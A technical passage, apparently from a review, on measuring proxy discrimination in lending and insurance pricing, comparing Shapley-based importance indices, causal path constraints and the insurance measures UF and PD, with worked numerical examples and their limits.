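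The main problem with interventional attribution is that it tests the model on people who cannot exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where the method can combine "never married" with "husband". The model's outputs for such people may be meaningless, since its training data contains none.

*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) shows that impossible cases can also make a fair rule look unfair. In its example, a company records "male" and "female" in separate columns and pays a bonus to employees who are male and met their goals, or who are female and met their goals. Every employee is one or the other, so the bonus depends only on the goals. But changing only the "male" entry for a man who met his goals makes him neither male nor female in the data, and he loses his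 bonus. Interventional attribution would therefore give some credit to the gender columns.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are true to the model, which is what a rejected applicant needs. To test this, they trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict who would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by importance and set them to the average one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking placed some features that the model hardly used too high. Similarly, a woman with a low blind score can raise it by changing her working hours but not by changing the gender entry.

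Observational values are true to the data, which suits a scientist who wants to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended on them. They fitted a lasso, a regression method that tends to pick one input from a correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the lasso had left out. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated inputs, interventional values reflected the correlations better too. The result therefore depends on both the fitting method and the attribution method.

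Chen and colleagues suggest that observational Shapley values could help detect a model that implicitly depends on an attribute its developers left out, although they note that a simple correlation analysis could do this too. The controversy has continued, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes both positions and computes both kinds of Shapley value for four prediction tasks based on US census data.

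The interventional version is of little use to a regulator concerned about proxies. The observational figure of 0.18 shows that gender and the score are related, but it isn't evidence that the bank has used gender. The first-order and total indices are more informative when reported separately. Iooss and Prieur explain that an input with a total index of zero and a positive first-order index must be correlated with the other inputs.

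### Putting gender first or last

The Shapley effect gives equal weight to every order of revealing the inputs. Frye and colleagues argue that the order should reflect what people know about causes. For example, if one input fully determines another, a user might want to give all the credit to the cause, but the symmetry axiom requires an equal split. They therefore drop this axiom and let the user choose how much weight each order gets. The resulting asymmetric Shapley values still satisfy the other three axioms.

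Gender adds 0.36 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so if the order with gender first has weight w, gender's share of the blind score is 0.36w.

| Order | Weight w | Gender | Part-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender first | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Both orders equally | 1/2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Gender last | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Frye and colleagues call an explanation distal if it puts causes before their effects and proximate if it does the reverse. Gender may affect working hours but not the other way round, so a distal explanation puts gender first. With two inputs, these two orders again give the first-order and total indices, so choosing an order means choosing between those indices.

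They tested the distal version on a neural network trained on the Adult income data, placing age, sex, native country and race before the other inputs. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, relationship, occupation and weekly hours. Sex accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. That contribution is larger than it appears, because 76% of the people were in the larger income group, which left little accuracy to attribute to any input.

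*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but changes what it means to know an input. For example, it replaces the average score among men with the average score that would result from making applicants men. A man who doesn't work part-time has a blind score of 1. If gender affects working hours, it contributes 0.3 to his score, the same as under observational attribution. If a third factor explains the correlation between gender and working hours, gender contributes zero, as under interventional attribution. The same score and data can therefore give either answer, depending on which causal explanation one assumes.

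### Listing the same proxy more than once

A Shapley effect also depends on how many columns carry the same information, which is why listing part-time work twice lowers gender's share of the blind score from 0.18 to 0.12. With m copies, gender gets credit only if it comes before all of them. This happens in one of every m + 1 orders, so its Shapley effect is

0.36 / (m + 1).

With seven copies, the effect is 0.045, so the blind score meets a 5% limit, which it far exceeded with one copy. An auditor can also raise the figure by adding columns that identify gender, such as a form of address. If the data contain k columns that identify gender, their combined share is 0.36k / (k + m). Adding one such column to the original example raises this share from 0.18 to 0.24.

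This can happen without anyone adding copies on purpose. A bank may well have columns for contract type, weekly hours and salary, which all overlap with part-time work. Chen and colleagues found the effect in health records of 25,535 people, using a linear model that predicts death within five years based on age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, but not to the model, its observational Shapley values were not zero and the other features became less important.

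One remedy is to treat all the copies as a single input, which restores the figure of 0.18. But with real data, somebody has to decide which columns overlap enough to belong together. The first-order index avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the other inputs. An asymmetric Shapley value that places gender first also avoids it, and both stay at 0.36 however many copies there are.

### Which influence is acceptable?

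Even a perfect measure of gender's influence through part-time work would not show whether that influence is wrong. Part-time workers may earn less and find it harder to repay a loan, which would give the bank a legitimate reason to consider working hours. Similarly, an employer may need people who can lift heavy boxes, even if more men than women can.

Datta and colleagues leave this question to human experts rather than settling it mathematically. Their method finds each use of a proxy and passes it to what they call a normative judgement oracle, which represents the experts who decide whether that use is appropriate. The model counts as discriminating by proxy only if the experts object to at least one use.

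Legal scholars disagree about how these experts should decide, and Tschantz summarises several of their positions. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a proxy can produce the same outcomes that a ban on using the attribute was meant to prevent, so the reasons behind the outcomes are secondary. Westreich and Grimmelmann object to the process, because an employer should not be able to do indirectly what it may not do directly. Alexander and Cole are more hesitant. In their view, the law forbids even statistically accurate discrimination partly to catch the inaccurate kind and partly because openly using race or sex reinforces negative attitudes. Neither reason clearly applies to an accurate proxy that nobody has noticed.

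Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes comparing decision tools by their total proxy power and preferring the one with the least. Lawmakers could later set caps as they learn how strong different proxies are. Such caps would be close to an importance constraint, but they would require agreement on how to measure proxy power.

Kilbertus and colleagues let people record their judgement in the causal graph. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute affects it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. Someone with what they call the benevolent viewpoint objects only to paths that pass through a variable labelled as a proxy. Suppose gender affects whether someone works part-time. The blind score passes if the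 bank labels part-time work as resolving and fails if the bank labels it as a proxy.

### Limits on particular causal paths

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along certain causal paths, and they fit a fair model by constraining this effect during optimisation. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) defines the effect along a path as the difference between two hypothetical outputs. In the bank example, these are the score if everyone were a woman and the score if the change from woman to man applied only along the chosen path, with everything else as it would be for a woman.

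If gender affects working hours and nothing else links the two, the direct path in f = aA + bX has an effect of 2a and the path through part-time work an effect of 1.2b. Banning the direct path gives the blind score, which is also the score with a zero total index. Banning the combined average effect of both paths gives the gap-removing score, which is also the score with a zero first-order index.

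With more inputs, a path-specific constraint can express rules that neither index can. Suppose the bank also has a variable G, which is +1 for people with an unbroken employment record and −1 for people with gaps. It matches the gender code for 70% of applicants and, within each gender, is unrelated to part-time work. The average score X + G differs by 2.0 between men and women, of which 1.2 comes through part-time work and 0.8 through employment gaps. A regulator might accept the first part because working hours affect income, but reject the second because many gaps are due to childbirth.

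The bank can comply by using the score X + G − 0.4A, which removes the 0.8 on average and leaves the 1.2. Gender's first-order index falls from 40% to 20%, while its total index rises from zero to 5%. This score would fail a strict limit on the first-order index because of the influence through working hours, which the regulator accepts, and a strict limit on the total index because of the correction the regulator wants.

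An auditor can apply the same rule with an asymmetric Shapley value by revealing part-time work first, gender second and employment gaps last. This order credits gender only with what it adds once part-time work is known. Gender's share is then 4% for the original score and zero for the corrected one.

Frye and colleagues tested a similar idea on two simulated sets of university admissions. In the fair set, the university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the unfair set, men also received more referrals, which the data did not record, and the university admitted 64% of men and 36% of women. The raw rates hardly differed between the sets, but when they placed department before gender, the value for gender was close to zero in the fair set and clearly positive in the unfair one.

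The bank needs each applicant's gender to calculate the corrected score. Without it, the only way to block the path through employment gaps is to drop G, which also discards whatever the gaps reveal about repayment within each gender. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a justified influence and an unjustified one reach the model through the same input. If the model can't use the protected attribute, blocking the unjustified influence also removes the justified one.

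None of these methods determines which paths are acceptable. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves this to ethical standards and the context of the decision. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives the example of a path from race to university admission through a test score, which some people might consider legitimate. If every path is considered unacceptable, path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness.

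### Objections to the causal approach

People who agree about which paths are acceptable may still disagree about which paths exist, and data often cannot show who is right. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two causal graphs that produce identical data. In the first, gender affects a variable X₁, which affects the outcome. In the second, gender affects the outcome directly, the outcome affects a variable X₂, and X₁ is the sum of gender and X₂. The best prediction of the outcome is X₁ in both cases. If X₁ is a resolving variable, this prediction is acceptable in the first case, because gender influences it only through X₁, but in the second case the same prediction is X₂ plus gender.

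We can sometimes use data to tell causal graphs apart if we assume that effects never cancel out exactly. But Kilbertus and colleagues point out that exact cancellation is natural when people design models, since a model may be fair because two influences cancel. The bank's score, which removes the gap, is an example.

An analyst doesn't always need the whole graph. Frye and colleagues calculated asymmetric Shapley values for the Adult data by assuming only that four inputs, including age and sex, come before the rest. They warn that a wrong assumption would defeat the purpose, and they recommend having an expert check it. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that drawing even an uncertain graph forces people to state their assumptions, which others can criticise. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) treats the choice of which variables to label as proxies or resolving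 variables as a deliberate judgement that depends on the situation.

A deeper objection is that the idea of changing someone's ethnicity may not make sense. Nobody can assign ethnicity at random in an experiment. It is also hard to say what the change would include, since a person who had always belonged to another ethnic group might have had different parents, grown up in a different neighbourhood and gone to a different school. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that such interventions are very hard to conceptualise, especially for an individual.

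They propose intervening on proxies instead. For example, an employer can change the name on a CV and require that the change not affect the distribution of scores. If the name affects none of the other inputs, leaving it out of the model is enough. But if names have influenced earlier employers, and therefore how much work experience people have, the model can use experience only after subtracting the part due to the name.

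That part is difficult to estimate. If the employer predicts experience from names and subtracts the prediction, it also removes differences that have nothing to do with how people react to names, because ethnicity can affect experience in other ways. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as a fair version of the input. A model that ignores names can also still depend on ethnicity through postcodes, and intervening on names does not address this unless somebody labels postcodes as a proxy and intervenes on them too.

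## Can reliance on proxies be measured separately from differences between groups?

An insurance price has a natural benchmark, the expected cost of the customer's claims. Insurance researchers have used this benchmark to separate how much prices differ between groups from how much an insurer relies on guessing which group a customer belongs to. They call such guessing "proxy discrimination". Their definition is one of several rival ones, and it requires no assumptions about causes.

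### How a blind price guesses a customer's gender

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example of a health insurer that knows whether its customers smoke. The table shows the number of claims per year of cover.

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32/133 = 0.241 | 4/24 = 0.167 | 36/157 = 0.229 |
| Non-smokers | 28/131 = 0.214 | 48/301 = 0.159 | 76/432 = 0.176 |

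If the insurer ignores gender, it expects 0.229 claims a year from a smoker. This is the average of the rates for female and male smokers, weighted 85% and 15% because 85% of smokers are women. Only 30% of non-smokers are women. Since women claim more often than men, the insurer charges smokers more partly because they smoke and partly because they are probably women.

The same holds for any blind price. Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of customers with permitted characteristics x who belong to group d. This is the full-information price. The blind price is

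μ(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) P(d | x),

where P(d | x) is the share of customers with characteristics x who belong to group d. The guess about the customer's group enters through P(d | x), even if nobody at the insurer ever calculates it.

Lindholm and colleagues remove the guess by replacing P(d | x) with weights that are the same for every customer, such as each group's share of the whole portfolio. They call the result a discrimination-free price. In the example, women account for 45% of the years of cover, so the insurer gives the women's rate a weight of 45% for smokers and non-smokers alike. The price falls to 0.200 for smokers and rises to 0.184 for non-smokers, which shrinks the difference between them from 0.053 to 0.016. Most of the original difference therefore arose because smokers were more likely to be women, who have the higher rate.

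Pope and Sydnor had proposed essentially the same procedure in 2011. Lindholm and colleagues added a probabilistic justification and showed that the new prices may not cover the insurer's costs. In the example, the prices bring in enough for 110.77 claims, but there were 112. The insurer can close the gap by raising the weight on the women's rate to 48.3%. The gap doesn't arise if the effects of the permitted characteristics and the protected attribute simply add up.

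A blind price involves proxy discrimination only if the permitted characteristics carry information about the protected attribute and the attribute affects expected claims among people with the same permitted characteristics. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car insurer with detailed data on how people drive. If gender doesn't improve the prediction of claims once the insurer has this data, the blind price is already discrimination-free, even if the insurer could infer a driver's gender from the data.

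### One measure for the gap and one for the guess

*Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the distinction with two measures, each between 0 and 1. The first, UF, measures demographic unfairness and is the first-order index of the protected attribute D.

The second measure, PD, is new. It starts from the set of all prices that avoid proxy discrimination, which have the form

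c + Σ_d v_d μ(X, d).

The constant c and the weights v_d must be the same for every customer. No weight may be negative, and the weights may sum to at most 1. Weights that sum to less than 1 give a mixture of a discrimination-free price and a flat fee, which Lindholm and colleagues allow because a flat fee treats everyone alike. PD is the average squared distance from the insurer's price to the nearest price in this set, divided by the variance of the insurer's price:

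PD = min E[(π(X) − c − Σ_d v_d μ(X, d))²] / Var(π(X)).

Here π(X) is the insurer's price for a customer with permitted characteristics X. To calculate PD, an auditor regresses the price on the full-information prices for each group, with limits on the coefficients. PD is the share of the price's variance that this regression leaves unexplained. The auditor does not need to know how the insurer arrived at the price.

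Their main example has two groups, D = 0 and D = 1, and one permitted characteristic X, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and could represent how much someone drives. The probability that a customer belongs to group 1 equals X, and the full-information price is 1/2 + X + D. Since the best guess of D is X, the blind price is 1/2 + 2X. Half of its slope reflects the risk of driving more, and the other half comes from guessing the group.

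X averages 1/3 in group 0 and 2/3 in group 1. The variance of these averages is 1/36 and the variance of X is 1/12, so UF is 1/3. For PD, the full-information prices are 1/2 + X for group 0 and 3/2 + X for group 1. Any weighted sum of them is linear in X, with a slope equal to the sum of the weights, which is at most 1. The nearest such price to 1/2 + 2X is 1 + X. The difference between them is X − 1/2, which has variance 1/12, and 1/2 + 2X has variance 4/12, so PD is 1/4.

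The table compares four prices that all average 1.5.

| Price | UF | PD | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + 2X (blind) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| 3X | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1.00 |
| 1 + X (discrimination-free) | 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5/4 + X/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.17 |

Removing the guess halves the gap between the groups but leaves UF at 1/3, because the variance of the price shrinks along with the gap. A limit on PD can therefore rule out the blind price and allow 1 + X, while a limit on UF either allows all four prices or rules them all out.

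Another example in *What is fair?* shows that UF can also be zero when PD is high. Two permitted characteristics, X₁ and X₂, and a protected attribute D are normally distributed, with variances of 2 and pairwise covariances of 1. Expected claims, measured as a deviation from their average, are 2X₁ − 3D, so X₂ has no effect on claims once X₁ and D are known. The best guess of D from X₁ and X₂ is (X₁ + X₂)/3, which makes the blind price X₁ − X₂. Because X₁ and X₂ are equally correlated with D, their difference is independent of it, and the price satisfies full demographic parity. Yet X₂ is in the price only because it helps to guess D. The nearest price without proxy discrimination is X₁/2, which gives a PD of 0.75.

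A limit on UF is therefore no limit on PD, and a limit on PD is no limit on UF.

The bank example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the bank uses predicted repayment as its credit score and leaves out gender. UF is 0.36 whatever the reason people repay, but PD depends on that reason:

- If repayment depends only on working pattern, the full-information prediction is X, and so is the blind one. PD is 0.
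- If it depends equally on working pattern and gender, the full-information prediction is 0.5X + 0.5A and the blind one is 0.8X. The nearest score without proxy discrimination is 0.5X, so PD is (0.3/0.8)² = 0.14.
- If it depends only on gender, the blind prediction is 0.6X. Working pattern has no effect of its own, so only a constant score avoids proxy discrimination, and PD is 1.

The bank ranks applicants in the same order in all three cases. UF needs only the scores and the applicants' gender, but PD also needs a model of who repays.

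### Where PD and proxy discrimination come apart

PD depends on the scale of the price, though adding a constant leaves it unchanged. Lindholm and colleagues state that multiplying a price by a positive number also leaves PD unchanged, but their example contradicts this. The price 3X is 1.5 times the blind price minus 0.75, and its PD is 4/9 instead of 1/4.

This matters in practice because insurers add margins. If an insurer adds 20% to the discrimination-free price 1 + X, PD rises from 0 to 0.03, although the insurer isn't inferring anyone's protected attribute. The problem is worse for credit scores, because their units are arbitrary. In the second of the bank's three cases, halving every score gives 0.4X, which has a PD of 0, without changing any applicant's rank. A lender would have to convert its scores into predicted repayment for PD to be meaningful.

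PD also rises when prices depart from expected claims for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute. It reaches its maximum of 1 if prices are uncorrelated with expected claims in every group, as they would be if an insurer set them at random. Lindholm and colleagues defend this by arguing that if claims costs don't explain prices at all, any price differences between customers must be undesirable. Such differences may be undesirable, but they aren't proxy discrimination. Some insurers adjust renewal prices according to how likely a customer is to leave, which would raise PD even if that likelihood were unrelated to gender or ethnicity.

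In other cases PD is zero even though the insurer does guess group membership. Suppose that in the driving example the probability of belonging to group 1 falls from 87.5% at X = 0 to 12.5% at X = 1. The blind price becomes 1.375 + 0.25X. People who drive more still cost more, but they are less likely to belong to the expensive group, which offsets three-quarters of the effect of driving on the price. Since the slope of 0.25 is below 1, the price belongs to the permitted set and PD is 0.

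Lindholm and colleagues mention a stricter version for blind prices, with no constant and with weights that sum to exactly 1. It would detect the hidden guess, but the ratio in this case would be 9, so one could no longer read it as a share of the variance.

### Which characteristics are responsible?

To find which inputs cause a high PD, Lindholm and colleagues apply the first-order index, the total index and the Shapley effect to the residual, which is the difference between the insurer's price and the nearest price without proxy discrimination. Their only change to these measures is to divide by the variance of the price instead of the variance of the residual, so that the Shapley contributions sum to PD.

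In the example with two normally distributed characteristics, the residual is X₁/2 − X₂, and the contributions are as follows.

| Contribution to PD | X₁ | X₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Shapley | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

All three point to X₂, the input that affects the price only through the guess. The ordinary Shapley effects for the price X₁ − X₂ instead give the two inputs equal importance, because the price depends on them symmetrically.

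### Ethnicity in a motor insurance portfolio

Lindholm and colleagues applied the measures to motor policies from a large multinational insurer, from around 2000. The data cover 165,511 years of driving and 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded each customer's ethnicity to monitor which groups bought insurance, but did not use it for pricing. To protect the insurer, the researchers replaced the ethnic groups' names with random numbers and hid the names of all inputs except age.

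| Group | Years of cover | Claims per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,317 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 3,925 | 0.246 |
| 3 | 14,363 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 20,240 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 112,667 | 0.238 |

Group 1's claim rate is about 50% higher than that of most other groups. The researchers predicted claims with a neural network and compared three prices.

| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Full-information | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
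| Blind | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

Leaving out ethnicity reduced UF by more than a quarter. Removing the guess at ethnicity as well, which gives the discrimination-free price, left 83% of the blind price's UF. Most of the difference between ethnic groups in the blind price therefore comes from characteristics that predict claims within each group. All three prices would exceed a 5% limit on the first-order index, including the one with no proxy discrimination.

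PD is a ratio of squares, so a value of 0.00277 is less negligible than it looks. Its square root is 0.053, which means that the typical distance from the blind price to the nearest permitted price is about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. The preprint of the study, *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024), also adds or subtracts an artificial cost for everyone in group 1 and recalculates the blind price. Increasing the group's claims by 5.5% nearly doubled PD to 0.00531, and reducing them by 11% lowered it to 0.00102. Lindholm and colleagues conclude that the original value is practically significant. PD therefore responds to realistic changes in costs, but deciding how much proxy discrimination is too much still requires judgement.

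Customers also differ widely around the average. PD was highest in group 1, with a sharp peak among drivers aged about 20. UF also peaked at that age, at about 0.3, and was around 0.05 for drivers over 40. The discrimination-free price had nearly the same peak in UF as the blind price.

One hidden input, covariate 17, contributed most to PD by both the first-order index and the Shapley attribution. It has five levels, and 17.1% of group 1 are at level 3, compared with between 0.6% and 1.8% of the other groups. Weighted by years of cover, group 1 makes up 9% of the portfolio but about two-thirds of the customers at level 3, so the insurer can guess the group of a level 3 customer fairly well. Some of these customers paid for up to 0.06 more claims a year than they would have under the nearest price without proxy discrimination. The portfolio average was 0.25 claims a year. The surcharge depends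 only on permitted characteristics, so customers from other groups with the same characteristics pay it too.

Age contributed only moderately to the residual, even though young drivers in group 1 were the most affected. Both findings can be true because the attribution identifies which inputs produce the residual, and the breakdown by age shows which drivers it affects most.

The Shapley attributions for covariates 11 and 18 were negative, and Lindholm and colleagues take this as a sign that these covariates reduce proxy discrimination. But the exact formula can't give a negative result, because knowing another covariate never lowers the variance explained. The negative values must come from the approximation. With 18 covariates there are more than 260,000 sets, so the researchers used a neural network to estimate how much variance each set explains and a sampling method to combine the estimates.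 A negative value is therefore not a good reason for an insurer to keep a covariate in its model.

### Splitting the effect of a single characteristic

PD gives one number for a whole portfolio. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, instead ask what happens to a price when one characteristic of a customer changes. They split the blind price into two roles by writing

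ν(x, x′) = Σ_d μ(x, d) P(d | x′).

The first argument of ν, x, determines the expected claims in each group, and the second, x′, determines the guess about which group a person belongs to. When x and x′ are equal, ν is the blind price. The direct effect of a characteristic is the rate at which ν changes when the characteristic changes only in x, and the proxy effect is the rate when it changes only in x′. These effects add up to the slope of the blind price with respect to that characteristic.

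With two groups, the proxy effect is the change in the probability of belonging to group 1, multiplied by the difference in expected claims between the groups. It is zero if either factor is zero, consistent with the two conditions for proxy discrimination.

In the driving example, ν is 1/2 + x + x′, so the direct and proxy effects are both 1. In the version where the guess hides part of the effect of driving, the direct effect is 1 and the proxy effect is −0.75. This method therefore detects the guess, which PD does not.

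Derivatives make no sense for categories such as occupation, which can't change by a tiny amount. Abootalebi and colleagues therefore convert the categories into numerical coordinates without losing information. They then move in a straight line from the customer's old profile to the new one and add up the direct and proxy effects along that line. This is the Aumann–Shapley method, a version of Shapley's rule for continuous quantities, and it divides the whole price change exactly between the two effects. However, the split depends on predictions for customers who can't exist, because the points along the line describe people who are partly in one category and partly in another.

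The split is easy to check in the bank example because the example is linear. Suppose repayment depends equally on working pattern and gender, so the blind score is 0.8X. If an applicant stops working part-time, the score rises by 1.6. Of this, 1.0 is the direct effect, and 0.6 arises because the bank now thinks the applicant is more likely to be a man.

Abootalebi and colleagues tested the method on two data sets, with gender as the protected attribute. The first is a public collection of about 100,000 motor liability policies from a 2015 pricing competition. Women made up 37% of the customers and had expected claims about 33% lower than men with the same characteristics. Older customers were slightly more likely to be men, so the proxy effect of age was positive. It was far smaller than the direct effect and, judging by the fitted figures, raised a typical customer's price by less than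 0.1% per year of age. When the researchers redrew the customers' genders to make the link with age about ten times as strong, the proxy effect grew about tenfold, but the direct effect was still larger.

Their model of gender used only age, which they describe as the only clearly significant predictor. This is surprising, because one of the occupations in the data is "housewife", and it raises doubts about how realistic the gender column is. A small proxy effect in these data is weak evidence that the effect would be small for insurers whose records reveal more about gender.

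The second data set comes from a European insurer that did not disclose the line of business. It contains 172,559 records with eleven categorical inputs. Women's expected claims were 7.7% higher than those of comparable men, and a model predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.62. For 1,000 customers, the researchers changed one input at a time and split each price change into a direct effect and a proxy effect. Ignoring signs, the median direct effect was 9.6% of the average price and the median proxy effect was 0.24%. Only one proxy effect in twenty exceeded 1.11% of the average price.

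In that data set, the level of one input that mattered most for claims was associated with fewer claims and with being a woman. The direct effect lowered the price for people at that level. The proxy effect raised it slightly, which made the price difference between men and women smaller for this input.

Abootalebi and colleagues conclude that the insurers concerned don't need to make costly changes to their pricing, but warn against generalising. A proxy effect occurs only when an input reveals group membership and costs differ between groups. In the study of ethnicity, both conditions held for group 1.

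### Can an insurer estimate the benchmark?

The accuracy of PD and the direct and proxy effects depends on the estimate of μ(x, d), the expected claims for every combination of permitted characteristics and group. To estimate it, an insurer needs to know which group its customers belong to, and many insurers don't collect this information. Lindholm and colleagues point to earlier work in which they trained a single neural network to predict both claims and group membership. They report that the network gives accurate estimates even when only some customers have stated their group.

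*What is fair?* also describes a way to calculate a discrimination-free price without estimating μ(x, d). The insurer fits an ordinary blind model but weights each past customer by P(d)/P(d | x). In the health insurance example, a male smoker gets a weight of 0.55/0.15, or about 3.7, because men are rare among smokers, and a female smoker gets 0.45/0.85, or about 0.5. Smoking and gender are then independent in the weighted data. The method still needs reliable estimates of P(d | x) from a representative sample. It also gives a few unusual customers a lot of influence. Only four of the 112 claims in the example came from male smokers, but their claim rate gets more than half the weight in the new price for smokers.

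Some combinations of protected attributes and other inputs don't occur at all. If one of the inputs is the type of college a customer attended, no data can show the expected claims of a man with a degree from a girls' college. Lindholm and colleagues suggest either dropping the input or assuming that the difference in expected claims between men and women is the same for every type of college, which the insurer can't check.

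### Is it enough to remove the guess?

Removing proxy discrimination from a price can leave large differences between groups or even widen them. In the version of the driving example where the guess hides part of the effect of driving, group 1 pays 0.06 less than group 0 on average under the blind price and 0.25 less under the discrimination-free price. The gap widens because group 0 drives more and pays the full cost of that driving under the discrimination-free price.

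*What is fair?* gives a more realistic example, a health insurance portfolio in which women are 35 on average and men 45. Costs rise with age, women aged 20 to 40 have extra costs for possible pregnancies, and men of all ages cost less than women. Women's claims cost 47.5 on average and men's 35.0. Under the discrimination-free price, women pay 36.2 and men 43.0, because the price spreads the cost of pregnancies over both genders while older customers, who are mostly men, still pay more. This gap of 6.8 is about twice as large as under the blind price, where women pay 39.7 and men 42.8. If age and gender are strongly correlated, the gap under the discrimination-free price exceeds the gap under the full-information price.

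Lindholm and colleagues accept that such gaps occur and prove that avoiding proxy discrimination guarantees neither demographic parity nor equalised odds. They give several reasons for not requiring insurers to equalise prices between groups. Insurance regulators have focused more on how insurers calculate prices than on the outcomes for each group. Parity also depends on who buys from a company, so two insurers could use the same formula and only one would comply. To comply, different insurers would have to treat the same customer characteristics differently, which would be hard to explain to customers. The usual methods for equalising prices also adjust each customer's price according to their group, which is direct discrimination.

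The exact value of PD also depends on a company's mix of customers, because both the average squared distance and the variance do. But if a price has a PD of zero for one insurer, it also has a PD of zero for any other insurer with the same kinds of customers and the same expected claims, even if the proportions differ. A UF of zero doesn't carry over in this way. An insurer can therefore promise in advance to avoid proxy discrimination, but it can only find out afterwards whether its groups pay the same on average.

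None of this answers someone who objects to the difference between groups itself. A driver in group 1 who pays more because of a car or an address may not care whether the insurer used it to infer the driver's group. Lindholm and colleagues recognise that such differences are easy to understand and can damage an insurer's reputation. They expect companies to monitor them and in some cases reduce them, which would require a separate limit on UF.

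## Does a low importance score show that a model is fair?

An insurer that wants to narrow the difference between what two groups pay could cap UF, the first-order index of the protected attribute. A lender could similarly cap gender's Shapley effect. Both could stay well below a strict cap and still treat the groups very differently, partly for arithmetical reasons and partly because an importance index leaves out facts such as where the lender sets its cut-off and who would have repaid.

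### Dilution

The earlier example of savings showed that an unrelated input can lower gender's share of the score without narrowing the gap. The input doesn't need a large weight to do this. Suppose the model gains inputs that each have the same weight as part-time work, are independent of all other inputs, and equal +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the others. One such input halves gender's Shapley effect, from 0.18 to 0.09, and leaves the gap at 1.2. Three lower the effect to 0.045, which meets a 5% limit.

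The fall is not entirely misleading, because a gap of 1.2 matters less when scores are more spread out. Under the blind score, the bank approved 80% of men and 20% of women. If it now lends only to applicants with the highest value on X and on all three new inputs, it approves 10% of men and 2.5% of women. The difference has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 7.5, but a man is still four times as likely as a woman to get a loan. The new inputs cut both rates by the same factor, so they don't change the ratio between them, which is what the four-fifths rule uses.

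It makes no difference to the index whether the new inputs are useful. One that has nothing to do with repayment dilutes gender's share as much as savings do. (Listing the same proxy twice also lowers the Shapley effect, but then nobody's score changes.)

### Small groups

The index gives little weight to small groups. If a group makes up a share p of the applicants and its average score differs from everyone else's by g, the two averages lie (1 − p)g and pg away from the overall average. They explain a variance of

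p(1 − p)²g² + (1 − p)p²g² = p(1 − p)g².

For two equal groups, p(1 − p) is 0.25, which gives the bank's 0.36 for a gap of 1.2. For a minority of 2%, p(1 − p) is 0.0196, so the same gap gives a value about 13 times smaller.

The same blind score can meet a 5% limit on either the first-order index or the Shapley effect if the protected attribute is instead membership of an ethnic minority that makes up 2% of applicants. If only 20% of the minority avoid part-time work, compared with 80% of everyone else, the bank approves 20% of the minority and 80% of the rest, which is the same disparity as between women and men. But ethnicity has a first-order index of 4.2%, compared with 36% for gender, and a Shapley effect of 2.1%. The limit also allows a worse case, in which a bank rejects every applicant from the minority and approves half of everyone else, because ethnicity explains only 2% of the variation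 in its decisions.

In the motor insurance data, one of the five ethnic groups accounted for 2.4% of the years of cover, so its prices could have been far out of line without much effect on UF.

An auditor can correct for size by weighting applicants so that each group counts equally. For the bank that rejects the whole minority, the index then rises from 2% to 33%. Small groups do create a statistical problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that the disparities auditors find in small intersectional groups are often noise, and it proposes tests that adapt to group size. But the factor p(1 − p) does not protect against noise, because it stays the same however much data the auditor has.

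### Scores and cut-offs

Lenders use scores to approve or reject applicants, and an attribute that explains a small share of the variance in scores can still produce a large difference in approval rates. Suppose there are equally many men and women, their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and men score 0.459 higher on average. Gender's first-order index is then 5%, which would just meet a 5% limit. The table shows the results at three cut-offs, measured from the overall average score.

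| Cut-off | Men approved | Women approved | Ratio | First-order index of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1% | 40.9% | 0.69 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 10.9% | 0.50 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0.34 | 0.6% |

The ratio is below four-fifths at every cut-off and falls as the bank becomes more selective. As in the earlier hiring example, an index of the decision does not help when the bank approves few people.

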